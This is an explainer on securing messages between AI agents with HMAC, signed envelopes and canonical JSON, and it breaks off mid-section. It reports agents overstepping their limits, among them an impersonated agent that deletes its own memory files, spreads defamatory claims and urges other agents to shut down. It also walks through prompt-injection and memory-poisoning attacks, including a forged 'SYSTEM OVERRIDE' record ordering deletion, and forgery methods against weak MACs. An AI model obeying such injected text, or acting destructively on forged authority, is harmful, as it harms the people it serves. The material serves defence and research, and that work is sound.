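# Authenticating messages between AI agents with HMAC and AWS Signature Version 4

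## Why must an agent check who sent a message?

Message authentication checks that a message came from a holder of a particular cryptographic key. It usually comes with an integrity check, which confirms that the message has not changed since someone signed it. Web services have relied on both for decades. Two common tools are HMAC, which uses a hash function to combine a secret key and a message into a short check value (the tag), and AWS Signature Version 4 (SigV4), the HMAC-based scheme for signing requests to Amazon Web Services.

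AI agents are a newer use for these tools. An agent is a program in which a language model reads text and acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run outside actions such as a payment or a file deletion. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes the cycle that such systems share: a user sends a message, the software around the model forwards the conversation to it, the model emits a tool call, and the software executes the call. For a refund, the model produces only a short piece of formatted text, perhaps the name of a refund function with an order number and an amount, and ordinary code issues the refund. Simpler systems than the word "agent" suggests also work this way, and Kodathala's list includes a support chatbot that can issue refunds and a workflow step that starts when an email arrives.

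Suppose an online shop runs two agents. A planning agent reads customers' complaints and decides how to resolve them, and a payments agent has the tool that sends money. The planning agent asks the payments agent to refund $120 on order 81. If the model inside the payments agent accepts the request, its next output is a tool call that sends the $120.

### How messages reach an agent

The refund request could reach the agent in several ways. A member of staff could type it into a chat window or email it. The planning agent could send it over A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol for messages and tasks between agents. Text also arrives through MCP (Model Context Protocol), which connects agents to tools and data, because the model reads whatever a tool returns. Many systems connect their parts with a queue, a service that stores each message until the receiver collects it. Agents often share a memory,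 a store of notes that one agent writes and another reads days later.

Shared memory is easy to overlook because agents use it without sending each other messages. OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its ranked lists of software security risks, describes a case close to the shop's in *Agentic AI* (2025). An attacker writes false refund policies into a memory that several customer service agents consult, and the agents then pay out refunds under those policies. In larger systems the sender may belong to a different organisation, since agents often act for different stakeholders, as *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) points out.

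By the time the model runs, these routes have merged. The context is all the text a model reads before it produces its next output. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, writes it as

x = S ‖ M ‖ T

where S is the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), M the records from memory, T the output of tools, and ‖ means "joined end to end". The model receives one sequence of tokens, the small units into which software cuts text. Leong gives the example of a file-management agent whose memory holds an instruction to preserve files. An attacker adds a second record with the heading "SYSTEM OVERRIDE", a critical priority and a notice that the agent's access has gone up, followed by an order to delete everything. The record contains no malicious code. It is a sentence in an official tone, and so is "approved by the owner" at the end of a refund request.

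Researchers disagree somewhat about how well a model can distinguish the sources of the text it reads. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agents of Chaos* that instructions and data are "fundamentally indistinguishable" once both are tokens. They conclude that prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it in order to steer what the model does, is a structural feature rather than a fixable bug. But Leong found that simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of four open-weight models could identify, with 97.5% to 100% accuracy, whether text had system, user, memory or retrieved-document formatting, so some trace of the source does survive inside the model. Accuracy fell to chance, however, when Leong removed the role markers and delimiters, so the classifiers were detecting formatting rather than trustworthiness.

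The distinction hardly matters for the payments agent. A forged record in memory does come from memory, so a model that labels it correctly still can't tell whether the approval inside it is genuine. Models differ in how often they obey such claims, but even a model that rarely obeys them has only the text to go on, and a true "approved by the owner" has the same characters as a false one. The agent needs provenance, a record of where a message came from and who handled it, in a form that the sender can't produce just by writing it in the message.

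### Five questions about one refund

"Is this message genuine?" bundles together several questions that need different kinds of evidence.

| Question | Usual term | What goes wrong with the refund if nobody asks |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone change the bytes? | Integrity | $120 becomes $1,200 on the way to the payments agent |
| Who held the key? | Authentication | Some other program wrote the request under the planning agent's name |
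| Is the message fresh? | Protection against replay | Someone sends the genuine request a second time and the shop pays $240 |
| May this sender ask? | Authorization | The planning agent really did ask, but its limit is $100 |
| Is what it says true? | None in common use | The planning agent may ask for $120, but order 81 arrived in perfect condition |

Other sources divide the list differently. Kodathala uses two questions, who is asking and whether that caller may perform the action. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* repeats six principles from a software consultancy, which include authentication, authorization and data integrity but don't list freshness or truth separately. The finer division is useful because checking that the bytes are intact and that the right key signed them does not catch a replay, which is a captured valid message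 that someone sends again. A receiver that makes only those two checks will pay twice if a payment request is replayed.

The wording of the second question is also deliberate, because cryptography can establish only that whoever produced a message had a certain key. If a thief has copied the planning agent's key, the thief's requests will pass the check.

A program can answer the first three questions using the message, a key, a clock and a record of what it has already accepted. Checking authorization also requires a policy, which someone has to write, and checking whether the message is true requires evidence from outside it, such as the courier's delivery record for order 81.

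### Who might forge the request

The most familiar attacker is an outsider who can watch or interfere with network traffic between the two agents but has no account or key. This person might raise the amount in the request, or record the request and send it again.

Another agent in the same system may have its own credentials and a legitimate reason to contact the payments agent, so a malicious request from it can look routine. OWASP's catalogue of threats includes a rogue agent that impersonates a financial approval agent and injects fraudulent transactions. In a subtler version, the rogue agent routes a fraudulent payment through several low-privilege agents, whose partial approvals together authorize a payment that no human has reviewed.

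An attacker may also be someone who can write to the memory or the queue. Leong's threat model centers on this attacker, who can add memory records or influence tool output but holds no keys and cannot change the system prompt or the software outside the model. In an ordinary company, many people and programs may have such write access. Any of them could leave a refund request where the payments agent will find it, without intercepting anything.

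The last attacker is a customer who sends the shop a complaint containing a hidden instruction. The planning agent reads it and itself composes a request for $120 on order 81. The request is unaltered, fresh and signed with the right key, and if $120 is within the planning agent's limit, it is also authorized. Security engineers have long called a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning one that an attacker deceives into using privileges the attacker lacks. According to Kodathala, identity checks are decisive when the injected text comes from someone other than the user whose authority the agent is exercising, such as a stranger who claims to be the owner, but when the injection takes effect under that user's own authority, only the limits on what the user may do still constrain it.

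### Why a secure connection is not enough

TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind "https" web addresses, is the standard protection for traffic between two programs. When a connection opens, the server presents a certificate to prove that it controls its name, and the two ends agree on temporary keys. Each end then encrypts what it sends and adds a check value, so that someone intercepting the traffic can't read the data or change it unnoticed. The receiving program removes the encryption and the check value and keeps only the plain message.

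If the planning agent calls the payments agent directly, TLS protects against most of what the outsider can do. TLS protects less if the request passes through a queue. The planning agent sends the refund request to the queue service over one TLS connection, and the payments agent later collects it over another. Neither connection protects the request while it is stored in the queue, which may be for a second or for days. The second connection shows that the bytes came from the queue service and weren't altered after they left it. It doesn't show who put them in the queue or whether anyone edited them there, so a forged request can reach the payments agent over the same secure connection as a real one.

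Stronger security settings help only to a limited extent. With mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate, so the queue service can identify the planning agent at the first hop. The payments agent must still trust the queue service to report that identity correctly, if the service passes it on at all. Encrypting the disk protects against someone who steals it, but not against a program with permission to write, because the service encrypts forged requests as well as genuine ones.

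Message-level protection attaches a check value, called a tag, to the message instead of the connection. The planning agent computes a tag over the refund request and stores the two together in a queue, a database or shared memory. When the payments agent reads the request, it recomputes the tag and compares the two values. If someone edits the stored request, the tags won't match, and someone without the key can't produce a valid tag for a new request. An old request copied back into the queue will still match, so the agents need a separate way to detect replayed requests. The tag also doesn't hide the text, so TLS is still useful for encrypting it in transit.

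OWASP (2025) lists unprotected traffic of this kind as ASI07, "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication", one of ten entries in a list released in December 2025 with input from more than 100 contributors. *Agentic Security*, a slide deck by the list's co-lead (Sotiropoulos, 2026), describes the category as messages between agents that an attacker can spoof, alter or replay. The typical cause is an internal bus, a shared channel like the shop's queue, on which agents exchange plans and results without message integrity or sender authentication. Unlike the refund example, the deck's example shows why senders need to know who is receiving. An attacker registers a fake agent on an A2A network by cloning a real agent's descriptor. Other agents accept it as a peer and send it their coordination messages, which the attacker can then read or modify. The deck recommends message signing and mutual authentication.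 Its summary of ASI07 also lists a lack of "semantic validation", a check on what a message means, which a signature cannot provide.

It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the launch post for the list, says that the ten risks are not theoretical and names a real incident or exploit for six of them. For ASI07, which is not one of the six, the post mentions only spoofed messages that misdirected "entire clusters" of agents, and gives no place or date.

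### Spoofing in the "Agents of Chaos" study

Shapira and colleagues provide better documented evidence, although most of it concerns people impersonating an agent's owner rather than agents impersonating each other. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to break a handful of agents in a live laboratory. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine with persistent memory, email, a shell and a Discord account, and had a human owner with authority over it.

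One of the researchers changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of the owner of an agent called Ash. This did not fool Ash in the channel where the two had already been talking, because Discord gives every account a permanent user ID and Ash noticed that the researcher's ID had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. There, Ash could not see the earlier conversation or its own suspicions, and it accepted the display name and tone as proof of identity. It began preparing a system shutdown, deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of past interactions, and let the researcher change Ash's name and reassign administrative access.

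After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same method to report an invented emergency, with defamatory claims about a named person, and told Ash to spread the story. Ash emailed it to its full mailing list and tried to post it on a social network for agents. Only an unrelated account suspension prevented the post.

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, though this works only on platforms that have such IDs. They argue that any system that relies on presented identity without cryptographic or multi-factor proof remains open to the same attack. The private-channel case supports them, because the evidence that would have exposed the impostor was available throughout, but whether the agent checked it depended on what was in the model's context.

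In a third case, a researcher persuaded Ash, without impersonating anyone, to co-write a "constitution" for running the Discord server and to save a link to it in memory. The document was on a web page that the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added "holidays" with special rules, and on one of them Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. The researcher also added a table of banned members, and Ash removed people from the server based on it. This was a failure of integrity, because the text changed while the link in Ash's memory stayed the same. A check value for the agreed version, stored beside the link, would have exposed every later edit if something outside the model had checked the page against it.

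Other failures in the study had little to do with forged identity. Two agents, Doug and Mira, ran file commands for a researcher who was not their owner and did not pretend to be. A perfect identity check would not have changed the outcome, because the agents had no rule about who could ask them to run commands. By Kodathala's count, seven of the study's eleven main cases are failures of identity or authorization. Even by that count, neither identity checks nor authorization checks would have prevented the other four.

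The study gives no failure rates, and its agents did refuse some attacks. Several researchers tried to pose as an owner and failed before one succeeded through a private channel. In another test, an agent rejected more than fourteen variations of a false administrator tag. A researcher also emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner, Andy, and warning that a thief now controlled Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the story and congratulated each other on Discord for catching the trick. But they had checked it by asking Andy's Discord account, which replied that it was still Andy. A thief in control of the account would have answered the same way, so the agents would also have rejected the warning if it had been true. OWASP recommends that several agents agree before any critical decision, but agreement adds little when all of them rely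 on the same account.

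## How does HMAC authenticate a message?

The simplest check value for a message is a hash. A cryptographic hash function turns a message of any length into a short, fixed-length value, and changing a single character of the message produces a completely different one. SHA-256, which *Length-extension attacks are still a thing* (2025) describes as the most widely used hash function, outputs 256 bits, or 32 bytes.

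A plain hash does not protect a refund request in the shop's queue, because someone who can rewrite the request can also rewrite its hash. SHA-256 is a public function with no secret input, so the attacker can change $120 to $1,200, run SHA-256 on the new text and replace the old hash with the result. When the payments agent recomputes the hash, it matches the stored one.

The agents therefore need a calculation that the attacker can't repeat. They share a key, a secret string of random bytes, and mix it into the hash. Cryptographers call such a keyed calculation a message authentication code (MAC), and HMAC is one example. The ordinary code around each model does the arithmetic, so the key doesn't have to be in either model's input.

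### Hashing the key and the message together

The obvious way to use the key is to put it in front of the message and hash both, tag = SHA-256(key ‖ message), but this is vulnerable to length-extension attacks. An attacker who has seen one genuine message and its tag can, without the key, compute valid tags for longer messages that begin with the genuine one.

The weakness comes from the way SHA-256 handles long inputs. It processes them in 64-byte blocks and keeps a 256-bit internal state, which starts at a fixed public value. For each block, a compression function combines the current state with the block to produce the next state. The state after the last block is the hash. SHA-256 fills that last block with padding, which consists of a marker byte, as many zero bytes as necessary, and the length of the input. The older functions MD5 and SHA-1 share this design, called the Merkle–Damgård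 construction.

The tag is therefore the complete internal state of SHA-256 after reading the key and the message. Anyone can load that state into their own copy of SHA-256 and continue hashing. Suppose the agents share a 16-byte key and the planning agent sends "order=81&amount=120" with its tag.

1. The key and the message take up 35 bytes. The attacker works out the padding that SHA-256 added, which is the marker byte, 20 zero bytes and an 8-byte length, for a total of exactly 64 bytes. This step requires the length of the key but not the key itself.
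2. The attacker starts SHA-256 from the genuine tag instead of the usual starting value.
3. The attacker hashes one more block, which contains "&amount=1200" and fresh padding for a total length of 76 bytes.
4. The output is a valid tag for a longer message, made up of the original text, the old padding and "&amount=1200".

When the payments agent checks the forged message, the hash state equals the genuine tag after the first block and the attacker's value after the second. Some stray bytes now follow the "120", but many programs keep the last value when a field appears twice, and such a program refunds $1,200. An attacker who doesn't know the length of the key can try the likely lengths. In the Cryptopals programming exercise *Break a SHA-1 keyed MAC using length extension*, the reader uses the same method to add ";admin=true" to a signed message.

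Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo found this flaw in the photo site Flickr in 2009. Outside applications signed their requests to Flickr with an MD5 hash of data that began with an 8-byte secret. Rizzo (2009) explained in *MD5 hash extension attack breaks API authentication of Flickr and others* that an attacker could send valid requests in the name of any application that used the service. Combined with other weaknesses, this could give the attacker access to the accounts of people who had authorized such an application. The researchers first notified Flickr on September 5, and on September 23 Flickr said it would deploy a fix that week.

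They listed ten other sites whose documentation described the same signing process, but had not tested them. One of the ten, Remember The Milk, investigated and found that its site was not vulnerable. Vimeo tried to fix its scheme by rejecting any request whose first parameter, after sorting, was not the application's key. This didn't work, because an attacker could leave that parameter first and still add data at the end.

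Developers still make this mistake. *Length-extension attacks are still a thing* describes it in the access tokens of BunnyCDN, a service that delivers files for websites. The article shows how to turn a token for "file=report.pdf" into a valid token for a query that ends with "role=admin". As a stopgap, it suggests adding a dummy parameter named "~", which sorts after all ordinary names, so an attacker can't append anything useful. The proper fix it gives is to use HMAC or a newer hash function without the weakness.

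The article also approves of putting the key last, as in SHA-256(message ‖ key), and cites a recent security proof. *Keying Hash Functions for Message Authentication* (Bellare, Canetti and Krawczyk, 1996) warns that if an attacker finds a collision, meaning two messages with the same plain hash, both messages get the same tag under this scheme, whatever the key is. The attacker can search for a collision without contacting either agent. The scheme is reasonable as long as nobody can find collisions in SHA-256, but HMAC relies on weaker assumptions about the hash function.

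### Two hashes and two constants

HMAC hashes twice. Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, the specification that Internet software follows, define it in a form equivalent to

HMAC(K, M) = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ M))

where H is the hash function, K the key and M the message. K₀ is the key with zero bytes added until it fills one block, which is 64 bytes for SHA-256. The constants ipad and opad (the inner and outer pads) consist of the bytes 36 and 5c, in hexadecimal, each repeated 64 times. The symbol ⊕ means exclusive-or (XOR), which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ.

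The XOR turns one key into two different blocks. The inner hash covers the first block and the message, and the outer hash covers the second block and the result of the inner hash. Bellare and colleagues chose the constants because they are simple to write down and differ in many bits. (Their 1996 paper prints the two bytes the other way round. A program that follows it will produce tags that standard software rejects.)

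Programmers check their code against published examples. *RFC 4231* (Nystrom, 2005), an Internet standards document, provides several that three independent implementations confirmed. One uses the key "Jefe" and the message "what do ya want for nothing?". With SHA-256, the calculation runs as follows.

| Step | Length in bytes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Key K | 4 | 4a656665 |
| K₀ | 64 | 4a656665, then 60 bytes of 00 |
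| K₀ ⊕ ipad | 64 | 7c535053, then 60 bytes of 36 |
| Input to the inner hash | 92 | The row above, then the 28-byte message |
| Inner hash | 32 | Stays inside the program |
| K₀ ⊕ opad | 64 | 16393a39, then 60 bytes of 5c |
| Input to the outer hash | 96 | The row above, then the inner hash |
| Tag | 32 | 5bdcc146bf60754e6a042426089575c7 5a003f089d2739839dec58b964ec3843 |

For the first byte, the letter J is 4a, or 01001010 in binary, and 36 is 00110110. They differ in five positions, so their XOR is 01111100, or 7c.

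Length extension fails because the inner hash stays secret. To add text to the message, an attacker would have to continue from the inner hash, which the tag doesn't reveal. An attacker could continue from the tag itself, but the result would be useless because it would match an outer input longer than 96 bytes. The receiver's outer input is always 96 bytes, however long the message is.

The second hash takes little extra computation. For this short message, plain SHA-256 runs the compression function once and HMAC runs it four times. On a long message, the extra runs make almost no difference. A program that uses the same key repeatedly can also process the two key blocks once and save the resulting states, which reduces the four runs in this example to two. Krawczyk and colleagues warn that the saved states need the same protection as the key, since anyone who has them can compute tags.

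### What an attacker still cannot do

Bellare and colleagues define the security goal as a contest. The attacker chooses messages one at a time and receives the correct tag for each, so each choice can depend on the earlier tags. The attacker wins by producing a valid tag for a message not already chosen. A MAC is secure if every attacker with a realistic amount of time and number of requests has only a negligible chance of winning.

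The assumption that an attacker can choose the messages is realistic in an agent system. A customer who writes to the shop influences the wording of the requests that the planning agent composes and signs. If the customer can also read the queue, they can see the tags on requests they helped to word.

The definition counts only new messages as forgeries, so it does not cover replays, which the agents have to catch with nonces or timestamps.

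Bellare and colleagues proved that HMAC meets this goal if the hash function has certain properties, but no one has proved it unconditionally. Their proof starts with a version called NMAC, which has two independent random keys, k₁ for the outer hash and k₂ for the inner hash. NMAC uses these keys as the starting states of the two hashes instead of adding them to the input.

Suppose an attacker forges a tag for a new message x. Either the inner hash of x is the same as the inner hash of a message the attacker has already asked about, or it is different. If it is the same, the attacker has found a collision in a hash whose starting state is secret. If it is different, the attacker has predicted the output of the outer compression function, under a secret key, on an input it has not yet processed. The chance of a forgery is therefore at most the sum of two others:

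ε(NMAC) ≤ ε(collision in the keyed inner hash) + ε(forgery against the compression function)

The proof covers every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet, because it shows how to use any successful forger to break the hash function with about the same resources. HMAC differs from NMAC only in that it derives both starting states from one key, by running the compression function on the two padded key blocks. The proof also applies to HMAC if an attacker can't distinguish the two derived states from independent random ones.

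In 2006 Bellare published a new proof that dropped the assumption about collisions and assumed only that the compression function is pseudorandom, meaning that without the key nobody can distinguish its outputs from random values. In *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024) put the strength of HMAC with SHA-256 against forgery at 128 bits, which corresponds to about 2¹²⁸ runs of the compression function.

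### Why collisions in the hash do not break HMAC

HMAC doesn't necessarily fail when researchers can find collisions in its hash function, as they can for MD5. An ordinary collision search begins at the function's public starting value, and an attacker can divide the work among thousands of computers. HMAC's inner hash begins with a secret block, so the attacker doesn't know the state from which the message is hashed. Two messages that collide from the public starting value will generally not collide from this secret state.

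The attacker can still look for collisions in the tags, but only the holder of the key can supply the tags. In the attack that Bellare and colleagues describe, the attacker collects tags until two messages of equal length, m₁ and m₂, have the same one, which may mean that their inner hashes are equal too. The attacker then asks for the tag of m₁ with an extra block at the end. If the inner hashes were equal, that tag is also valid for m₂ with the same extra block, which is a forgery.

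A birthday attack on HMAC with an L-bit hash requires about 2^(L/2) tags, all made with the same key. For MD5, whose output is 128 bits, that is about 2^64 tags. Krawczyk and colleagues estimate that a link carrying one gigabit per second would need 250,000 years to transmit the messages. For SHA-256, the attack would require about 2^128 tags.

Contini and Yin (2006) concluded in *Forgery and Partial Key-Recovery Attacks on HMAC and NMAC Using Hash Collisions* that an insecure hash can still greatly weaken HMAC and NMAC. They attacked both constructions using collisions in MD4, MD5, SHA-0 and a reduced version of SHA-1. In 2011, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the Internet's technical standards, saw no practical vulnerability in HMAC with MD5 but advised against using it in new protocols. A new agent system has no reason to take the risk, since SHA-256 is available almost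 everywhere.

### How long the key and the tag should be

An attacker who can't exploit the structure of HMAC can still guess the key. With one genuine message and its tag, the attacker can compute the tag under each candidate key on their own computer until one matches, and the shop can't detect the guesses. The test key "Jefe" has 32 bits, so there are about 4.3 billion keys of its length. Trying all of them at ten million guesses per second would take about seven minutes.

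Sönmez Turan and Brandão require a key of at least 128 bits. Krawczyk and colleagues strongly discourage keys shorter than the hash output, which is 256 bits for SHA-256. A key of 32 random bytes satisfies both. It has to come from a cryptographic random generator, because a made-up 32-character passphrase may be far easier to guess than its length suggests. The NIST draft also requires that a key for message authentication be used only for that.

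A key longer than one block is a bad idea, because HMAC replaces it with its hash. This adds no security and makes the long key and its hash produce identical tags. HMAC pads shorter keys with zeros, so "Jefe" and "Jefe" followed by a zero byte are in effect the same key. Giving every key the same length avoids both problems.

Guessing a tag unnoticed is hard, because only the receiver can confirm a guess. Some applications keep only the leftmost bits of the tag to save space. An attacker who makes N different guesses at a λ-bit tag succeeds with probability N/2^λ.

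| Tag length | Chance that one guess is right | Chance after a million guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 1 in 4.3 billion | 1 in 4,300 |
| 64 bits | 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1 in 1.8 × 10¹³ |
| 128 bits | 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1 in 3.4 × 10³² |
| 256 bits | 1 in 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 1 in 1.2 × 10⁷¹ |

Keeping only the first eight hexadecimal characters of an HMAC tag shortens it to 32 bits. If the payments agent checks a thousand requests per second and never locks anyone out, an attacker could try every possible 32-bit tag for one forged request in about 50 days.

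The NIST draft permits tags as short as 32 bits but calls for a careful risk analysis for anything below 64. It also requires applications that shorten tags to limit failed checks and to stop using the key once they reach the limit. In its example, a system with 64-bit tags that accepts a forgery risk of 2⁻⁴⁰ (about one in a trillion) may allow 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million) failed checks. Krawczyk and colleagues earlier advised keeping at least half of the hash output and never less than 80 bits, which means at least 128 bits for SHA-256.

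For messages between agents, the full tag is usually better. It adds 32 bytes to a request that is probably hundreds of bytes long. It also avoids the risk that an attacker could use the limit on failures to force the agents to replace their key, just by sending requests with random tags.

NIST's draft guideline SP 800-224 is meant to replace FIPS 198-1, the federal standard published as *The Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2008). *Proposed Withdrawal of FIPS 198-1, Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2025) gives two reasons: HMAC is built from a more basic function, so it fits better in NIST's series of guidelines, and the old text lacks the block sizes for the newer SHA-3 hash functions. NIST took comments on the withdrawal until July 23, 2025, and plans to withdraw the standard when it publishes the final guideline. In April 2026, NIST's overview page, *Message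 Authentication Codes*, still listed FIPS 198-1 as current and SP 800-224 as a draft. The HMAC formula is the same in both documents, but the draft does not approve SHA-1 for authenticating messages with HMAC, so systems that still use SHA-1 for this would have to move to another hash function.

### Why a tag is not evidence for anyone else

The payments agent checks a tag with the same key used to make it, so it could also have made the tag. Its check is still reliable because only the two agents are supposed to hold the key. If the payments agent did not write the request, the planning agent must have, unless someone has stolen the key.

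An outsider can't reason in this way. Suppose the shop discovers that it refunded $1,200 on order 81. The planning agent's records show a request for $120, but the payments agent's records show one for $1,200 with a valid tag. An auditor who obtains the key can confirm that the tag fits the message. But an attacker who had taken over the payments agent could have written that request and computed its tag afterward, and the record would look the same. The auditor, who now has the key, could also have made it. Sönmez Turan and Brandão describe a MAC's assurance as "not transferable to third parties". Digital signatures do not have this limit, because the key that checks a signature cannot create one.

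The receiver also learns less from a valid tag when more agents share the key. If the shop gives the same key to ten agents, the payments agent can conclude from a valid tag only that one of the other nine sent the request. Any of those nine could have written the name "planning agent" in the message.

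## What must a signed agent message contain?

A tag covers only the bytes the sender puts into HMAC. If the planning agent computes a tag over only "refund $120 on order 81", the payments agent can check those words, but an attacker can still change the sender's name, move the request to another customer's case, or send it again next week. The agents therefore put the request in an envelope, a set of labelled fields about the message, and compute the tag over the whole envelope.

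Ordinary agent messages already have some of these fields. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a minimal format with identifiers for the message, its conversation and the message it answers, plus a sender, a receiver, a type such as "request" or "confirm", and a timestamp, but no tag. The accompanying code copies the sender field into the receiving model's prompt, so the model reads whatever name the sender supplied.

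### The fields of the envelope

An envelope for the refund could look like this.

| Field | Value | What an attacker can do if the tag leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Version and type | 2, refund request | Relabel the message as version 1, which didn't require a nonce, or turn a draft into a request |
| Sender | planning-agent | Put the planning agent's name on a request from an agent with a lower limit |
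| Key identifier | plan-pay-7 | Relabel a request from the shop's test system as a live one, if both systems hold the same secret |
| Recipient | payments-agent-eu | Deliver the request to a second payments agent with the same key, which pays it again |
| Task | case-5512 | Move an approval from one customer's case to another |
| Content hash | SHA-256 of the request | Change $120 to $1,200 |
| Timestamp | 1796464800 (10:00 UTC on December 5, 2026) | Put the current time on an old request |
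| Nonce | 16 random bytes | Put a new nonce on a request that the agent has already paid |

The HMAC input includes the content hash instead of the full request, which keeps the input short. Kodathala does the same in the aiAuthZ gateway. The payments agent has to hash the request it received and compare the result with the content hash in the envelope. If it checks only the tag, an attacker can replace the request without changing the envelope.

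Even when the tag covers the sender field, the receiver needs to check that the named sender may use the key. *Agent Transfer Protocol* (Qiu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each organisation's server signs and stores messages for its agents. In one test, an attacker signed a message with a genuine key for the attacker's own domain but named another domain as the sender. The signature was valid, and the receiving server rejected the message only because it also compared the key's domain with the sender's. The system uses public-key signatures, but shared keys need the same comparison, so the payments agent's list of keys should show who may use each one.

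Because both agents sign with the same key, an attacker could also send the planning agent's own request back to it with a valid tag. The planning agent can detect this if the message includes the sender's and recipient's names, the tag covers them, and the agent checks them. Using a separate key for each direction also prevents the attack.

The key identifier is usually the least harmful field to leave out of the signed bytes, because a message relabelled with a different key's identifier will fail the check. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a protocol in which agents' messages carry evidence for their claims, leaves the identifier out. To prevent confusion, a receiver may hold only one key under each signer's name.

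The type field matters when agents sign several kinds of object with one key. In *When AI Agents Commit* (2026), every object has a label stating its protocol version and type, so a plan can't pass as a receipt. Ghosh's software adds such a label to the bytes just before signing and rejects any message that already contains one. So a signature on a grant, which gives an agent permission to ask for something, never works as a signature on a message.

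Including the version field under the tag prevents an attacker from changing the version, but the attacker can still remove the tag and present the message as one from an older program that doesn't sign. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) addresses this with AttestMCP, an extension that adds HMAC tags to MCP messages. The client remembers which servers have shown valid credentials and raises a warning if the credentials are missing later, but this can't help at first contact. Sharif's *MCPS*, a draft security layer for MCP, instead ties messages to a transcript of the exchange to prevent downgrades. For a system like the shop's, where one company controls both agents, it's simpler to reject every unsigned message.

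The signed MCP message in the code library *agentmesh 3.7.0*, documented on docs.rs, has only a payload, a timestamp, a nonce and a signature. Developers who use it must put the sender, recipient and task in the payload and write their own code to check them.

### Giving each message a single encoding

HMAC works on bytes, and JSON, the text format that many agent protocols use, allows many byte strings for the same data. These two lines describe the same refund:

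```
{"order": 81, "amount": 120.00}
{"amount":120,"order":81}
```

If the planning agent signs the first line and a database rewrites it as the second, the tag won't match, even though nobody has tampered with the message. Both agents therefore need to put the message into a canonical form, a single agreed encoding, before they compute the tag.

*RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a canonical form for JSON. Software that follows it removes the spaces between elements and sorts the field names, including those in nested objects, but keeps lists in their original order. It writes numbers as JavaScript does, so 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002. It escapes as few characters as possible and encodes the result in UTF-8, the usual encoding for text. The second line above is already canonical. The document is informational, not an Internet standard, but Ghosh uses it, as do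 Qiu and colleagues.

The scheme treats every number as a 64-bit floating-point value, a format that can't represent every integer above 2⁵³. If the software doesn't check for this, the order numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 produce the same bytes and therefore the same tag. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing numbers this large as text.

The scheme also forbids duplicate field names. A message could otherwise contain "amount":120 and then "amount":1200. If the program that checks the tag keeps the first value and the program that pays keeps the last, the tag is valid for $120 and the customer receives $1,200.

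In 2011, researchers at Ruhr University in Germany found a flaw of this general kind in Amazon's interface for SOAP, an XML message format. According to The Register (2011), Amazon's software verified signatures and interpreted the XML separately, so an attacker could modify partially signed documents. AWS (2011) acknowledged that it might have accepted requests with duplicate elements or missing signatures. An attacker with one unencrypted message could potentially have acted as another user. AWS corrected the errors and reported no effect on customers.

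The payments agent should therefore parse a message strictly and only once, and issue the refund from the same parsed data it used to check the tag. Ghosh found several inputs besides duplicate names that two parsers read differently.

A sender can avoid canonical forms by signing the exact bytes it sends. JSON Web Signature first converts the data to a string of letters and digits, so software along the way has no reason to rewrite it. Signing the exact bytes is probably easier if the queue stores messages unchanged. Canonical JSON is more useful when other programs need to read or resave the message, because it remains ordinary JSON after signing.

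### Two requests with the same tag

Suppose the agents join an instruction directly to an order number instead of using JSON. Joining "pay 10" to "01" gives "pay 1001", and so does joining "pay 1" to "001". HMAC produces the same tag for both because the bytes are identical, so a tag for a $10 refund on order 01 is also valid for a $1 refund on order 001. An attacker can substitute one refund for the other without knowing the key or exploiting a weakness in the hash function.

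AWS's first signature scheme was flawed because different requests could have the same signature. *AWS signature version 1 is insecure* (Percival, 2008) explains that the scheme split a request into names and values, sorted them by name, joined them without separators and computed an HMAC over the result. The requests "foo=bar" and "foob=ar" were therefore both signed as "foobar".

Percival's example is a website that lets visitors label documents with tags and stores the tags in SimpleDB, an Amazon database.

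1. The attacker asks for a very long label. After the first word, its text spells out the names and values of a second database field, with "owner" as the field and "Dr.Evil" as its value.
2. The website signs a request to store this text as one harmless label.
3. The attacker intercepts the request and divides the same characters differently, so that the label ends after the first word and the rest becomes a separate instruction.
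4. The joined string hasn't changed, so the signature is still valid, and SimpleDB makes the attacker the owner of the document.

The attacker had to see the signature, so HTTPS prevented the attack. But HTTPS wouldn't protect the shop from a customer who can read the queue.

Percival reported the flaw on May 1, 2008. Amazon found that it also affected its EC2 and SQS services, and released Signature Version 2 seven and a half months later. According to the blog post *Enigma rotors* (2008), early drafts of OAuth, a standard for giving applications access to accounts, contained a similar flaw. Amazon's storage service had used a different method, which AWS documentation shows with a line break between the main fields. Separators work as long as an attacker can't put the separator inside a field. SigV4, the current scheme, defines a canonical form for the request.

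### Length prefixes in AttestMCP

A length prefix keeps fields apart whatever they contain. The sender writes the length of each field in front of it, so the two requests above become "6:pay 102:01" and "5:pay 13:001".

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, uses length prefixes in a newer version of AttestMCP. Each tool call has the tag

σ = HMAC(K, s ‖ t ‖ hash(args))

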